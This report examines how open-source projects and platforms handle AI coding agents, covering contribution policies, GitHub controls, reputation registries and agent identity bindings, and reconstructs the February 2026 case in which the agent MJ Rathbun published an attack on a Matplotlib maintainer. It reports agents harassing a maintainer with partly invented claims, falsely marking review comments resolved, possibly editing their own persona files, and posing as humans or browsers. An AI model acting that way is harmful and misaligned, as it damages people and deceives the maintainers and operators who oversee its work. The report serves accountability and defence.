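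| Reviewers judge only the code | The widest choice of patches | Everyone waits longer for a review | The code contains a flaw that the review misses |

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) searched the guidelines of 1,000 popular projects and found only 118 policies on AI. Of these, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted work, 51 per cent required disclosure and 74 per cent required a human to take part. Projects that allow AI may still ban agents. The makers of uv, a tool for installing Python packages, support the use of AI for coding but state, "We do not allow autonomous agents."

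Matplotlib, the plotting library whose maintainer was attacked by MJ Rathbun, has one of the clearer rules. An earlier version of its *Contributing guide* asked people who used AI to make sure they understood and could explain their changes. The guide now forbids agents to open issues or pull requests or to post comments. People may use AI to understand the existing code or get ideas, but not to solve a problem they couldn't have solved without it. The pull request form has a space for disclosing AI use.

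The first rule in the table is weak because a maintainer can't see whether a contributor understands the code. Asking for a written explanation tests very little, because an agent can write a fluent one. A video call would be a better test, but few volunteers have time for one. The rule is still useful because it makes a person responsible and gives the maintainer a reason to close a pull request without a long argument.

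Requiring disclosure takes almost no effort, but undisclosed agents outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1 in Barrak and colleagues' data. Some of those projects may not have asked for disclosure, so the ratio doesn't measure how often contributors broke disclosure rules. Policies also use words such as "significant" and "substantial", as Hora and Robbes note, and these leave contributors unsure when to disclose.

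Vouching moves the decision to someone who knows the newcomer. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* mentions projects that now work by invitation only. For an agent, it is more useful to vouch for the operator, since the voucher can't know what model the agent will run next month. The agent's own helpful messages are a much weaker basis for vouching. OpenClaw's maintainers had to reconsider the social signals they used to decide whom to trust, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

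### GitHub's new controls

Since February 2026, GitHub has let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people who can already change the project's code (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Lists of pull requests have shown each contributor's role since April (GitHub, 2026). Projects can also stop outsiders from opening issues, the reports in which people describe bugs or request features (Visual Studio Magazine, *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only*, 2026).

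A milder control limits how many pull requests an outsider can have open in one project. Pull requests opened by an agent count towards the limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers of Homebrew, OpenClaw and AutoGPT who welcome the limits.

The limit would hardly have affected Kai Gritun. It sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, so even if every project had allowed only one at a time, it could still have sent at least 95. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring controls that work across projects.

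GitHub also plans to let contributors earn exemptions automatically through an earlier merge in the project, the age of their account or membership of an organisation. This would save maintainers work, but reputation farmers collect merges and aged accounts. An agent could fix one spelling mistake, wait a few months and then send unlimited pull requests. Projects would be safer if exemptions expired after a period of inactivity or a declared change of model. An exemption should also never reduce the review each patch gets.

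### AutoGPT lets agents in

AutoGPT, a project that builds software for AI agents, accepts pull requests from agents but makes them pass a series of checks. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes these checks through an interview with the maintainer Nicholas Tindle, who calls agents' contributions "somebody else paying for your compute".

AutoGPT first wrote better guidelines, but agents didn't read them. It then put instructions in files beside the code, where coding agents look for them, and warned there that it would automatically close any pull request that didn't follow its template. Agents began following the template before AutoGPT had turned on automatic closing. Tindle now treats a badly filled-in template as a sign that the contributor is probably human, and responds more kindly.

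The template has a section for a test plan, worded to prompt an agent to load further instructions, start the application and try out the change. Automated checks block code if the tests don't cover enough of it. An agent must link to the commit that fixed the problem before marking a reviewer's comment as resolved, because some agents had been marking comments as resolved without changing anything.

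AutoGPT also requires a signed licence agreement and closes the pull request if nobody signs within a week. Signing means logging in to GitHub through a browser on a separate site, which Tindle says agents are still bad at. Few operators want to give an agent that much access. The signature is therefore some evidence that a human stepped in, but the human may not have read the code. The check will get weaker as agents get better at using browsers.

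Tindle reports that AutoGPT now rarely receives pull requests that don't work, but it does get working code that doesn't fit the project's plans. This is one maintainer's impression, and AutoGPT has unusually good tools for handling agents. A volunteer with a small library may not be able to set up similar ones. AutoGPT's heavier review system, which starts eight agents for each pull request, was so expensive that the project now uses it only on very small or very large changes.

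### Should the author matter?

The case for judging only the code is stronger for agents than for people, because an agent's record is a less reliable predictor of its next patch. A correct fix is useful whoever wrote it. Ignoring the author also means that newcomers don't have to build a reputation first, and it removes the reason to submit an agent's work under a human name.

Some evidence suggests that agents' code deserves this treatment. Barrak and colleagues matched 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories and looked for six kinds of wasteful design. They found at least one in 10.4 per cent of the agents' changes and 10.3 per cent of the humans'. Reviewers can also learn something from a change without knowing who wrote it. Qi and colleagues gave a judge pairs of fixes by the same product in the same repository, without showing which one maintainers had merged.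 The judge preferred the merged fix in 33 of 40 pairs.

The main counterargument is about effort. Agents' pull requests in Barrak and colleagues' data were about four times as long as humans', and a maintainer who can't check everything needs some way to decide what to check. A maintainer quoted in Mitchell's *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers* (2026) asked how much time to spend on "something that you didn't spend any time on". Someone also has to maintain the code for years, and an agent's operator may have moved on by the time it needs repair, whereas a human contributor may come back to fix it. Despite his enthusiasm, Tindle thinks a maintainer can legitimately close a working pull request and write the fix themselves.

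Security is another reason to care who wrote the code. A reviewer looking for honest mistakes can miss a back door designed to look harmless. A good record doesn't rule out a back door, but if maintainers know who submitted the code, they at least have someone to question.

For most patches, a sensible compromise is for the project to consider who the author is when deciding how soon to review a patch and how much evidence to ask for, but to accept or reject it based on the code. A stranger's agent could go to the back of the queue and have to supply tests that show the fix working. Changes to passwords, permissions or the release process should get a full human review, even from a contributor with a hundred merges.

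Beginner tasks are different because many projects set aside simple problems, marked "good first issue", to teach newcomers how the project works. Matplotlib closes AI-generated solutions to these because it hopes the newcomers will stay. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* has a similar rule. An experienced maintainer could often fix such a problem in ten minutes. Explaining it to a beginner may take an hour, but this is worthwhile if the beginner later becomes a maintainer. GitHub's *Rethinking open source mentorship in the AI era* likewise argues for human relationships and passing on knowledge.

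It is reasonable for a project to reserve some tasks for people to practise on, even if it judges all its other code without regard to the author. Matplotlib reserves only problems that can wait, so users don't have to live with an urgent bug while someone practises on it. Agents with memory can also learn a project's habits, but that learning is easily lost because the operator can delete the memory file or lose interest, and the project has no say in it.

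### Public reputation registries

Maintainers now mostly judge each agent's history for themselves, but some developers want a shared record that any site could consult. The best-known design is ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, a public database that no single company controls.

ERC-8004 describes three registries. The first gives each agent a digital token as its identity, which points to a file with the agent's name, description and ways to reach it. The second holds ratings from the agent's clients, with optional tags and links to further details. The third holds the results of checks by outside validators, who might, for example, rerun the agent's task and compare the answers.

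A permanent public log is harder to alter than a profile page, so an operator can't quietly delete a client's bad rating. A client on one site can also see what happened on another. But the log proves only that a particular digital wallet posted a rating, not that the wallet's owner was a real customer or told the truth.

The simplest way to cheat is to invent customers. Suppose that 20 real clients give an agent an average of 60 out of 100. If its operator adds 30 ratings of 100 from other wallets, the average rises to 84. Barring owners from rating their own agents doesn't help if the registry can't tell who owns the wallets. Requiring proof of payment doesn't help either, since operators who pay themselves get the money back, minus fees. The standard warns of this kind of fraud, known as a Sybil attack, and leaves it to those who read the ratings to choose which reviewers to count.

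An operator can also sell an agent together with its ratings by transferring the identity token. The owner can update the agent's description or replace the model behind it and keep the old scores. An agent with bad scores can register again as a newcomer. A registry would be more informative if it showed these events next to the score, with separate averages for the periods before and after each sale or declared change of model. The registry could detect a token sale on its own, but it would have to rely on the operator to report a new model, and it would miss a private sale of the wallet's keys.

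Honest ratings can also mislead if reviewers withhold criticism. Friedman and Resnick recount that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was deserved, apparently because users feared retaliation. An operator with many wallets could retaliate against a critic's own agent on a much larger scale. Counting only ratings from reviewers one already trusts would remove most of the fake praise and retaliation, but a new agent would then start with no ratings that count.

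## Tying an agent to a responsible person

Ratings show how an agent has behaved, but someone the agent has cheated needs a person to hold responsible. A binding is a verifiable link between an agent's account and that person. TomWikiAssist named its operator, but this was not a binding because Wikipedia's editors couldn't verify it.

### Who learns the operator's name

Bindings differ most in who can find out the operator's identity. This affects how easily a victim can get redress and how much privacy an honest operator gives up.

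| Who learns the name | Example | Benefit | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A verified name on the agent's profile | A victim can contact the operator directly | Strangers can harass the operator | The named person is only a front |
| The platform | An account that the site has checked against an identity document | The site can suspend all of an operator's agents at once | The site can leak or exploit the name | The check is weak, or the agent moves to another site |
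| A third party that reveals it only on lawful demand | A state registry | Sites never learn the name, but a court can | Victims depend on the authorities, and operators have to trust them | Officials demand names for ever smaller matters |
| No one | A personhood credential | The operator stays private even from the state | A victim has nobody to sue | The holder rents the credential out |

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) notes that companies selling software for managing other firms' agents mostly register every agent and tie it to a verified person or organisation, so the platform knows who is responsible for it. This suits employers, who already know their staff. But a hobbyist whose agent visits twenty sites would have to trust all twenty with a copy of their passport.

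A straw owner can defeat any of these arrangements. This is a real person whose identity is tied to somebody else's agent because they were paid or pressured, or because their documents were stolen. The binding looks genuine but leads to the wrong person. A stolen login or key has the same effect, because it lets the thief's agent act under the victim's identity. An operator can also avoid the scheme as long as sites admit agents that have no binding.

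### Names that anyone can copy

Programs usually identify themselves to a website with a line of text that they send with each request. A program can put any name in that line, including another program's.

In October 2026, attackers posed as a popular consumer AI agent to test stolen usernames and passwords in bulk on an online marketplace. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the site received 414,210 visits under the agent's name in one week, all to the sign-in page, and that every sign-in attempt failed. Cequence, the security company that supplied the figures, counted only about two-thirds as many visits from genuine agents across five industries that week. Trusting the agent's name would have let the attack through, but blocking it would have shut out the real agent's users.

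Real agents also pass themselves off as ordinary desktop browsers. In September, a day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on the sites of a large telecom company. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed multi-factor checks and looked at bills. A browser update exposed it, because the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while almost all of this traffic switched within 48 hours. This suggested that one operator was updating a whole fleet.

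Cequence advises sites to ignore a visitor's name and watch what it does. This is a sensible way to spot password attacks, though Cequence also sells tools for doing it. It doesn't help identify who ran an agent whose behavior looked normal.

### From an identifier to a signed request

A checkable link between an agent and a responsible person needs several technical parts, each of which makes up for a weakness in the one before. Suppose Maria Keller wants her coding agent to work on an open-source project for a month.

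The agent first needs an identifier, a name that no other agent has. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving one to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and letting people look up information about that instance. An investigator would then know whom to question after an incident, and a user would know whom to ask to shut down a faulty system. According to the paper, identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that spend money or contact people.

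An identifier is only text, so an impostor can copy it. To prevent this, Maria's agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key to sign messages and publishes the other so that anyone can check the signatures. A valid signature shows that the sender held the private key but, as Lin, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Binding Agent ID* (2025), it doesn't show who was in control or which program was running. Someone who steals the key can run a different program and still produce valid signatures.

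Many organisations don't give each agent its own key. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6 per cent run agents on shared keys and only 21.9 per cent treat agents as having their own identities. After an incident, a shared key can't show which agent was responsible.

Maria next signs a statement that delegates limited powers to the agent's key. It might allow the agent to open pull requests on this project until 31 January but not to publish releases. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, describes a version based on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. It adds a digital token that identifies the agent, lists what it can do and records who delegated the task. A site can check the signatures and refuse anything outside Maria's list. Lin and colleagues object that this relies on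 central identity providers. They argue that one provider's agents may not be recognised by others, and that the data each provider stores would be a single point of failure.

Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to one another. If Maria's agent asks a second agent to test its code, the second should never receive more powers than the first, and may only need permission to read. OAuth handles one handover well, but according to Otsuka and colleagues, no standard in use as of April 2026 could verify a longer chain. A maintainer who found a problem in the second agent's work might be unable to trace it back to Maria.

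The agent also has to prove its identity to the sites it visits. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, does this by signing web requests:

1. The company that runs the agent publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent signs part of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and states where to find the key.
3. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. An attacker who copies the signed request can't use it on another site or after it expires.

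The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in 2025 on how agents can sign their requests to websites. By then, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was checking such signatures.

If the agent that the October attackers imitated had signed all its requests, the marketplace could have rejected the 414,210 fakes immediately. But a signature normally identifies the company that runs the agent, not the customer, so a site would learn that a request came from OpenAI's agent but not that Maria was the customer. Signatures also wouldn't have exposed the agent at the telecom company, because it claimed to be an ordinary browser and sites don't expect browsers to sign their requests.

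Maria must also be able to revoke the agent's powers if someone steals its key. She can add the credential to a public list of cancelled ones, which works only if sites consult the list. Or she can issue credentials that expire quickly and renew them automatically. If each lasts an hour, a thief has at most an hour once she stops renewing. But the agent then stops working whenever the renewal service does. Neither method undoes what the thief has already done, such as getting a harmful change merged.

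### A name split between two agencies

None of these parts settles who should hold the operator's name. China's national identity layer for agents divides the information between two government bodies, an arrangement that He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding. The authors work for organisations involved in the system, and the first author runs a company that owns part of the business operating it, but they are unusually frank about its weaknesses.

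Suppose that Chen Mei, who lives in Chengdu, runs a shopping agent and a coding agent. She proves her identity once, however many agents she has:

1. She opens an application from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. It sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which checks her face and that she is a living person.
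2. The ministry confirms to SIC that she is real and supplies a reference number, say 4817, but not her name. Any other organisation that uses the service gets a different number for her, so organisations can't use the numbers to match their records.
3. SIC gives her a digital identifier.

She then links each agent separately:

1. She installs SIC's connector, a small program, on her own computer.
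2. The shopping agent creates a pair of keys. SIC registers the public one and issues a signed credential that ties it to Chen's digital identifier.
3. China's internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.
4. She does the same for the coding agent, without another face check.

A company follows much the same route, but the system checks it against the state's register of organisations.

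When the shopping agent calls a service that requires a binding to a person, it presents a new proof based on its credential. The proof shows that a verified person is behind the agent without revealing who, and the service keeps it as evidence. Other services can accept agents without such a proof.

If the shopping agent starts three helpers through the same connector, they inherit its link to Chen and its private key. An investigator can trace a fraudulent purchase to the group but can't tell which of the four agents made it. This hardly matters to a court, because all four are linked to Chen, but it matters more to her if she wants to find and fix the fault.

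| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Chen's name and the number 4817 | Any record of her agents |
| SIC | The number 4817, Chen's digital identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
| CNNIC | The agents' addresses and public keys | Any link to a person |
| A service that an agent has used | The agent's address and the proofs from its calls | Any link to a person |

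Suppose the shopping agent cheats a seller. The seller gives the police the stored proof, which identifies the agent. A legal authority orders SIC to supply the agent's reference number and receives 4817. It then orders the ministry to identify the person with that number. Only the authority sees both which agent the number belongs to and which person it belongs to. The system doesn't notify Chen, and the seller can't find her without the authorities' help.

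This protects her well against companies, which hold nothing that contains her name. It also limits the damage from a break-in or a dishonest employee at either agency, since the thief would get names without agents or agents without names. It gives no technical protection against a state that orders both agencies to cooperate. He and colleagues acknowledge that only law and procedure keep the halves apart. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to review a whole trace.

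SIC can also build a detailed profile of Chen without knowing her name. Her two agents share the number 4817, so SIC can combine what it knows about them. Services can also compare their records of a single agent, because its address is the same everywhere. An agent's actions may reveal its owner too. If an agent books a family's medical appointments, for example, the bookings soon identify the family.

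Banning people is harder under this system. A service can block one of Chen's agents, but she can link another and return unrecognised. If an authorised agency formally asks, SIC can block her reference number, which blocks all of her agents. According to He and colleagues, it is still undecided which agencies may ask, whether a block would cancel existing credentials and how the owner could appeal.

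Someone who passes the identity check once can link any number of agents, so using a straw owner is cheap. A cap on agents per person would raise the cost of each agent linked this way, as it does with rented personhood credentials, and would inconvenience far fewer honest owners than repeating the face check for every agent.

### What China has put into use

In July 2026, He and colleagues wrote that the split-knowledge system had been built and was in internal testing, with a public launch planned by the end of September. There seems to be no public report of a launch since then. Their paper contains no figures on use, but they promise to publish some later, including how often investigators traced an agent, if the government permits it. They also say that no current Chinese law requires an owner to bind an agent through the system.

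China has started issuing identity codes to agents under a separate set of standards. On 26 June 2026, its standards agency released seven documents on how agents should connect to one another, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. State television presented the documents as a single identity framework for all AI agents, Cao reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). The documents are guidance, so companies don't have to follow them.

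The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes how, under these standards, a registration service verifies an agent, gives it a unique code and issues credentials that the service can later suspend or revoke. The description does not mention splitting the owner's identity between two agencies. At a ceremony in July, organisers issued the first 2,000 or so codes to agents in key industries, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). Issuing these codes is evidence that China can number agents, but not that the split-knowledge system works in practice.

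In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, began a trial of a third scheme, its own identity network, and invited companies, universities and developers to apply, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. An agent's owner in China may therefore soon have several registries to choose from, and operators of foreign websites would have to learn what each one checks.

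### BAID and proof of what ran

The Chinese design relies on owners to protect their agents' keys and treats a compromised computer as a separate problem. BAID (Binding Agent ID), a system by Lin and colleagues, is meant to make a stolen key less useful. The agent holds a numerical template of its owner's face and compares it with a new scan before sensitive operations. A blockchain holds a public entry for each owner and each agent, including a fingerprint of the agent's program and settings. When the agent acts, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the registered program ran. Each proof also verifies the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder steps without breaking the chain. Another check shows that a model's answer came from the expected server, such as OpenAI's.

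A thief would then need the registered program and a matching face as well as the key. But the face check may be weaker than it sounds, because the proof shows only that the numbers submitted as a new scan are similar to the stored template. It can't show that they came from a camera. Someone who copied the agent's files could perhaps submit the stored template as the new scan.

A proof of execution is also little evidence that the agent behaved well. If a malicious web page tricks Maria's agent into sending her money to a stranger, the registered program has still run as written and the proof is valid. And because the fingerprint covers the program's code, every software update requires changing the public entry.

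Making the proofs is slow. On an ordinary Apple M1 computer, the prototype took 15 seconds to prove the face match, 31 seconds for the settings and between 38 and 40 seconds for each of three turns of conversation, for a total of about two minutes and 43 seconds. Checking a proof took at most 93 milliseconds, so the agent's owner does nearly all the computing. If each turn kept taking about as long, a coding session of 100 turns would need more than an hour of proving. An owner might accept the delay for a large purchase, but probably not for replies to a maintainer.

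BAID and the Chinese system also protect privacy differently. A BAID owner proves that an approved institution has checked their identity, without revealing who they are. But the owner's public entry lists all of their agents, so strangers could see which agents share an owner, as they can with World's AgentBook, and anyone who connected one agent to Maria could find all the others. In the Chinese system, only SIC can see such a list. Lin and colleagues don't describe how a court would learn the name behind a BAID entry, though the institution that checked the owner presumably has it.

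If an agent runs on a model from an outside company, neither system would detect its operator replacing that model and keeping everything else the same. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's behaviour over time with its declared model, and making each delegation from a human expire. This could catch a secret swap. But a harmless change of instructions can also alter an agent's behaviour, so sites would need a way to avoid punishing owners for ordinary maintenance.

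### Should the law require a binding?

The case for making binding compulsory can be set out in four premises:

1. Agents will sometimes harm people, whatever precautions their operators take.
2. A victim can get compensation only from a legally responsible person, and an agent is not one.
3. Operators who cause harm will often not bind their agents voluntarily.
4. A legal duty would reach enough of these operators to justify the burden on everyone else.

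If all four are true, the law should require every public agent to have a binding.

Hardly anyone would dispute that agents will cause some harm, and a paper by He and colleagues argues at length that a person needs to be responsible for it. Monitoring an agent, rating it and restricting what it can do are all useful, but none of them gives a victim anyone to sue. The paper limits this argument to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud and breach of contract. The argument is much less persuasive for a rude comment, which the site can usually deal with by deleting it and suspending the account.

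Careless or dishonest operators would probably also avoid a voluntary scheme, although sites could press them to join by refusing agents without a binding. The claim that a law would reach these operators is doubtful. South Korea tried a similar law for people, requiring large websites from 2007 to verify the identity of anyone who posted. In 2011, thieves stole the personal data of some 35 million users from one company. The Constitutional Court struck the law down a year later, finding that illegal posts had not fallen noticeably and that users had moved to foreign sites.

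Operators who run their own models would be especially hard to identify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025) that anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and use or alter it without the developer's oversight. A law that made Anthropic and OpenAI check their customers' identities would not cover people who run agents on open-weight models at home.

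Supporters of a mandate can reply that such an agent still has to use other people's websites, so the law could require those sites to demand a binding. This works only if a site can recognise an agent, and the telecom company's visitor passed for an ordinary browser until an update exposed it. A site that can't tell agents from people has to either let hidden agents in or ask everyone for a binding, which could turn a law written for agents into an identity check for all users.

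Tying an agent to a named person could seriously harm anonymous speech. A nurse might use an agent to publish complaints about a hospital, or a dissident might use one to disguise a recognisable writing style. Both have the same reasons for anonymity as people who write without AI. A third party could hold their names in escrow and reveal them only on lawful demand. This would keep the names from the hospital and the website, but it would do little for a dissident who fears the government that can make the demand. Some people would also keep quiet because somebody could trace them, even if nobody ever did.

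He and colleagues state the surveillance objection to their own system bluntly. The state registers owners by their faces, only policy limits tracing, no one can audit a complete trace, the owner isn't told, and officials can switch off all of a person's agents. They reply that the scheme is voluntary, that businesses never see a name, and that neither agency can trace anyone on its own. The first defence would not apply to a compulsory scheme, and they accept that they would then have to reconsider whether the system was appropriate.

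A stronger form of escrow would encrypt the name so that, for example, three of five keyholders had to help unlock it. If a court, a data-protection authority and a civil-liberties group were among the five, the police could not trace an owner by themselves. He and his colleagues concede that such a scheme resists abuse better than theirs. But the keyholders would have to keep their keys safe for years, and if three lost their keys, even a justified trace would be impossible. A government might also insist on appointing all five keyholders.

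The paper suggests choosing between designs by asking whether operators have more to fear from companies or from the state. If companies are the greater danger, state escrow keeps names away from them. If the state is the greater danger, people should hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal, though an operator who has done harm can then refuse to reveal anything. Where the courts can't restrain officials, the paper's advice is "do not deploy escrow here". It leaves open whether China meets that condition.

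Even a well-designed national scheme would have trouble with an agent from abroad, because countries have not agreed to recognise each other's agent bindings. He et al. expect countries with strong courts to reject tracing requests from countries without them, and think agents' dealings with one another will split between the same two groups of countries. A French maintainer with a complaint about an agent bound in China would depend on the Chinese authorities to pursue it.

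The premises better support a narrower law. It could require a binding when an agent takes payments, signs contracts or publishes software that other programs install automatically, but not when it posts or comments. Pogorelec reports that in 85 per cent of the 281,627 agent visits that Cequence sampled, the agent only read pages or compared products, so most visits would need no binding. Banks and many shops already ask human customers to identify themselves, so an agent posing as a person there would still have to give a name, though it might be a straw owner's. But such a law would not have covered MJ Rathbun, because that agent did its harm with a blog post.

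## Tracing an agent account that has done harm

The account of the AI agent MJ Rathbun was not tied to a named person. When the agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Matplotlib software, in February 2026, he had to work out for himself what had happened and who was responsible. Shambaugh wrote four posts about the case and published the activity data he had collected.

### The attack on a maintainer

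The agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, was ten days old when it opened a pull request on 10 February, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*. The pull request changed how three files stacked columns of numbers, which the agent said would cut the time for that step by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the pull request because the agent ran on OpenClaw, according to its website, and because Matplotlib had reserved the task for human newcomers.

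Within about 40 minutes, a post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" appeared on the agent's blog. It used Shambaugh's past contributions and personal projects to argue that he had acted out of insecurity and prejudice. The agent linked to the post from the closed pull request and added, "Judge the code, not the coder." Shambaugh reports on The Shamblog that some of the post's details were invented.

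An apology beginning "I crossed a line" followed on 11 February. The attack soon disappeared from the website, but The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) could not establish whether the agent, its operator or GitHub had removed it. The agent kept sending code to other projects.

Shambaugh later explained that Matplotlib would not have merged the change from anyone, because the speed gain depended too much on the machine. But the post had already persuaded some readers. He estimates on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica then covered the story but had to retract its article, which attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

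Six days after the attack, the operator posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, check for replies on a timer and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

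The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. They said their only guidance after the agent reported the angry reaction was "you should act more professional". They did not explain why they left the agent running for another six days. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and the account stopped posting on GitHub.

### Why no single company saw everything

The operator ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps a program away from the owner's other files. The agent had its own accounts and none of the operator's, so a mistake or a break-in would not expose the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies. These choices scattered the evidence:

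| Who | What they would normally hold | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Each model company | The prompts and replies that went through its own model | Anything that went through a competitor's |
| GitHub | The account's posts, code and login records | The operator's private instructions |
| The email provider | The sign-up details and messages | What the agent did elsewhere |
| The operator | The persona files, chat messages and the machine's logs | Nothing, unless they deleted some of it |

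If one company's model read Shambaugh's refusal and another's wrote the blog post, the second company might have seen only a request for an essay about unfair treatment in open source. Each company would probably have seen the persona file, since OpenClaw sends it on every turn, but not the whole sequence of actions.

Only the operator could have established who ordered the attack, and the operator chose what to release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) still describes both the operator and the model as unidentified.

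### Reconstructing what happened

An investigator should first save the evidence, because an agent or its operator can delete a post in seconds. In this case the attack disappeared from the website, but The Register could still read it in the saved change on GitHub that had added it. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve the public record. That record shows what the account published and when, but it doesn't show who typed the words. It also doesn't include GitHub's private login records, so a victim who may go to court should promptly ask GitHub to keep those too.

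A victim can ask a platform to both remove an attack and preserve it, because the platform can hide the post from the public and keep a copy. The victim should still save their own copy, with the address and time, along with any comments that link to the post.

Shambaugh also charted the account's activity. A reader named Robert Lehmann had sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract the account's actions from GitHub, and Shambaugh extended it. On The Shamblog he reports a continuous 59-hour block of activity from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The attack came 8 hours after the block began.

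Hardly anyone could stay at a keyboard for 59 hours, so the chart is good evidence that a program ran the account. It does not show who gave the order, because an operator could have sent one message in the eighth hour without changing the pattern. Two people working in shifts could also have produced the same pattern, although that seems like too much effort for a matter involving a plotting library.

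Shambaugh tried to learn more from the times of day when the account was active, but decided he couldn't. Much of the activity consisted of replies to other people, so the peaks probably showed when American GitHub users were awake. Anyone repeating the exercise should separate replies from actions the agent started itself, though a timer can trigger those actions at any hour.

Shambaugh found a further clue in the writing style. The agent's posts were full of bold type, lists and dashes, and their tone was consistently grave. The operator's statement had spelling mistakes and rambled more. It also used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests somebody wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in.

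The comparison suggests that a model wrote the attack and a person wrote the statement, though that person may still have asked for the attack. An operator can also disguise style easily, by having a model rewrite a confession or by adding a few spelling mistakes to a machine's text. A stylistic match, such as matching apostrophes, is therefore weak grounds for accusing a named suspect.

Before trusting a confession, an investigator has to check that it comes from someone who controls the agent. Shambaugh asked any claimant to do this with a key:

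1. The claimant makes up a random string and sends it to him privately.
2. The claimant then posts the same string from one of the agent's accounts.
3. He checks that the two match.

The claimant has to send the string before the account posts it, because anyone can copy a string that is already public. The test also has a weakness specific to agents. MJ Rathbun answered strangers on GitHub, so an impostor might have sent Shambaugh a string and then asked the agent to post it. It would be safer to put the string somewhere the agent would not normally change at a stranger's request, such as the account's profile.

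The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which was evidence of the same kind of control. The persona file in the statement also matched one that the agent had posted, apart from several missing lines at the end. The match is limited evidence, because one person could have written to both places. Evidence of control on 17 February also doesn't prove who was in control on the 11th.

Investigators can also question the agent, but they should not rely on its answers. When asked whether it was human, MJ Rathbun said it was an AI assistant running on OpenClaw and declined to share its persona file, according to Longterm Wiki. In another comment, it said its operator had told it to stop wasting time on arguments, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself that advice. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and put little weight on it.

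The last step is to ask those in control to act. The Register wrote to the Gmail address attached to the account and got no reply. GitHub referred The Register to its terms on machine accounts, but did not say whether the owner of such an account must provide a working public address or answer complaints. So a victim may have nobody to write to except GitHub's abuse team. In this case the request to the operator seems to have worked, but only after the operator had chosen to come forward.

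### Did anyone order the attack?

Shambaugh has put odds on three explanations, which he sets out on The Shamblog:

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and posted the attack with no order or approval | 75% | The speed of the research, the 59 hours, the AI style, the persona file and the operator's denial |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, stayed anonymous, waited six days and gave a half-hearted apology |
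| A human posed as an agent | 5% | No attack of this type was known before, and people had posed as agents on Moltbook |

Most of the evidence in the first row counts against the third explanation but does little to distinguish between the first two. An agent following an order would also have researched quickly, written in the style of a model and worked through the night. If the 59 hours are equally likely with or without an order, the chart should not change the relative probability of the first two explanations.

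The evidence that does separate them is thinner. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if its operator wanted to cause trouble. Shambaugh also saw little reason to expect the post to become famous. However, somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story began to spread widely, and a person who planned to sell such a coin would have had a motive. Shambaugh thinks it more likely that strangers created it, and Longterm Wiki found no evidence linking the coins to the operator. The rest depends on whether one believes an anonymous statement, so 75 to 20 is a reasonable personal judgement rather than a measurement.

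Within the 75 per cent, Shambaugh considers two ways the agent could have become so combative. The operator may have written the persona file much as published, since lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" read like the work of a person in a hurry. Or the agent may have edited the file itself. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" first appeared in it, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two. He notes that the file is tame and has none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

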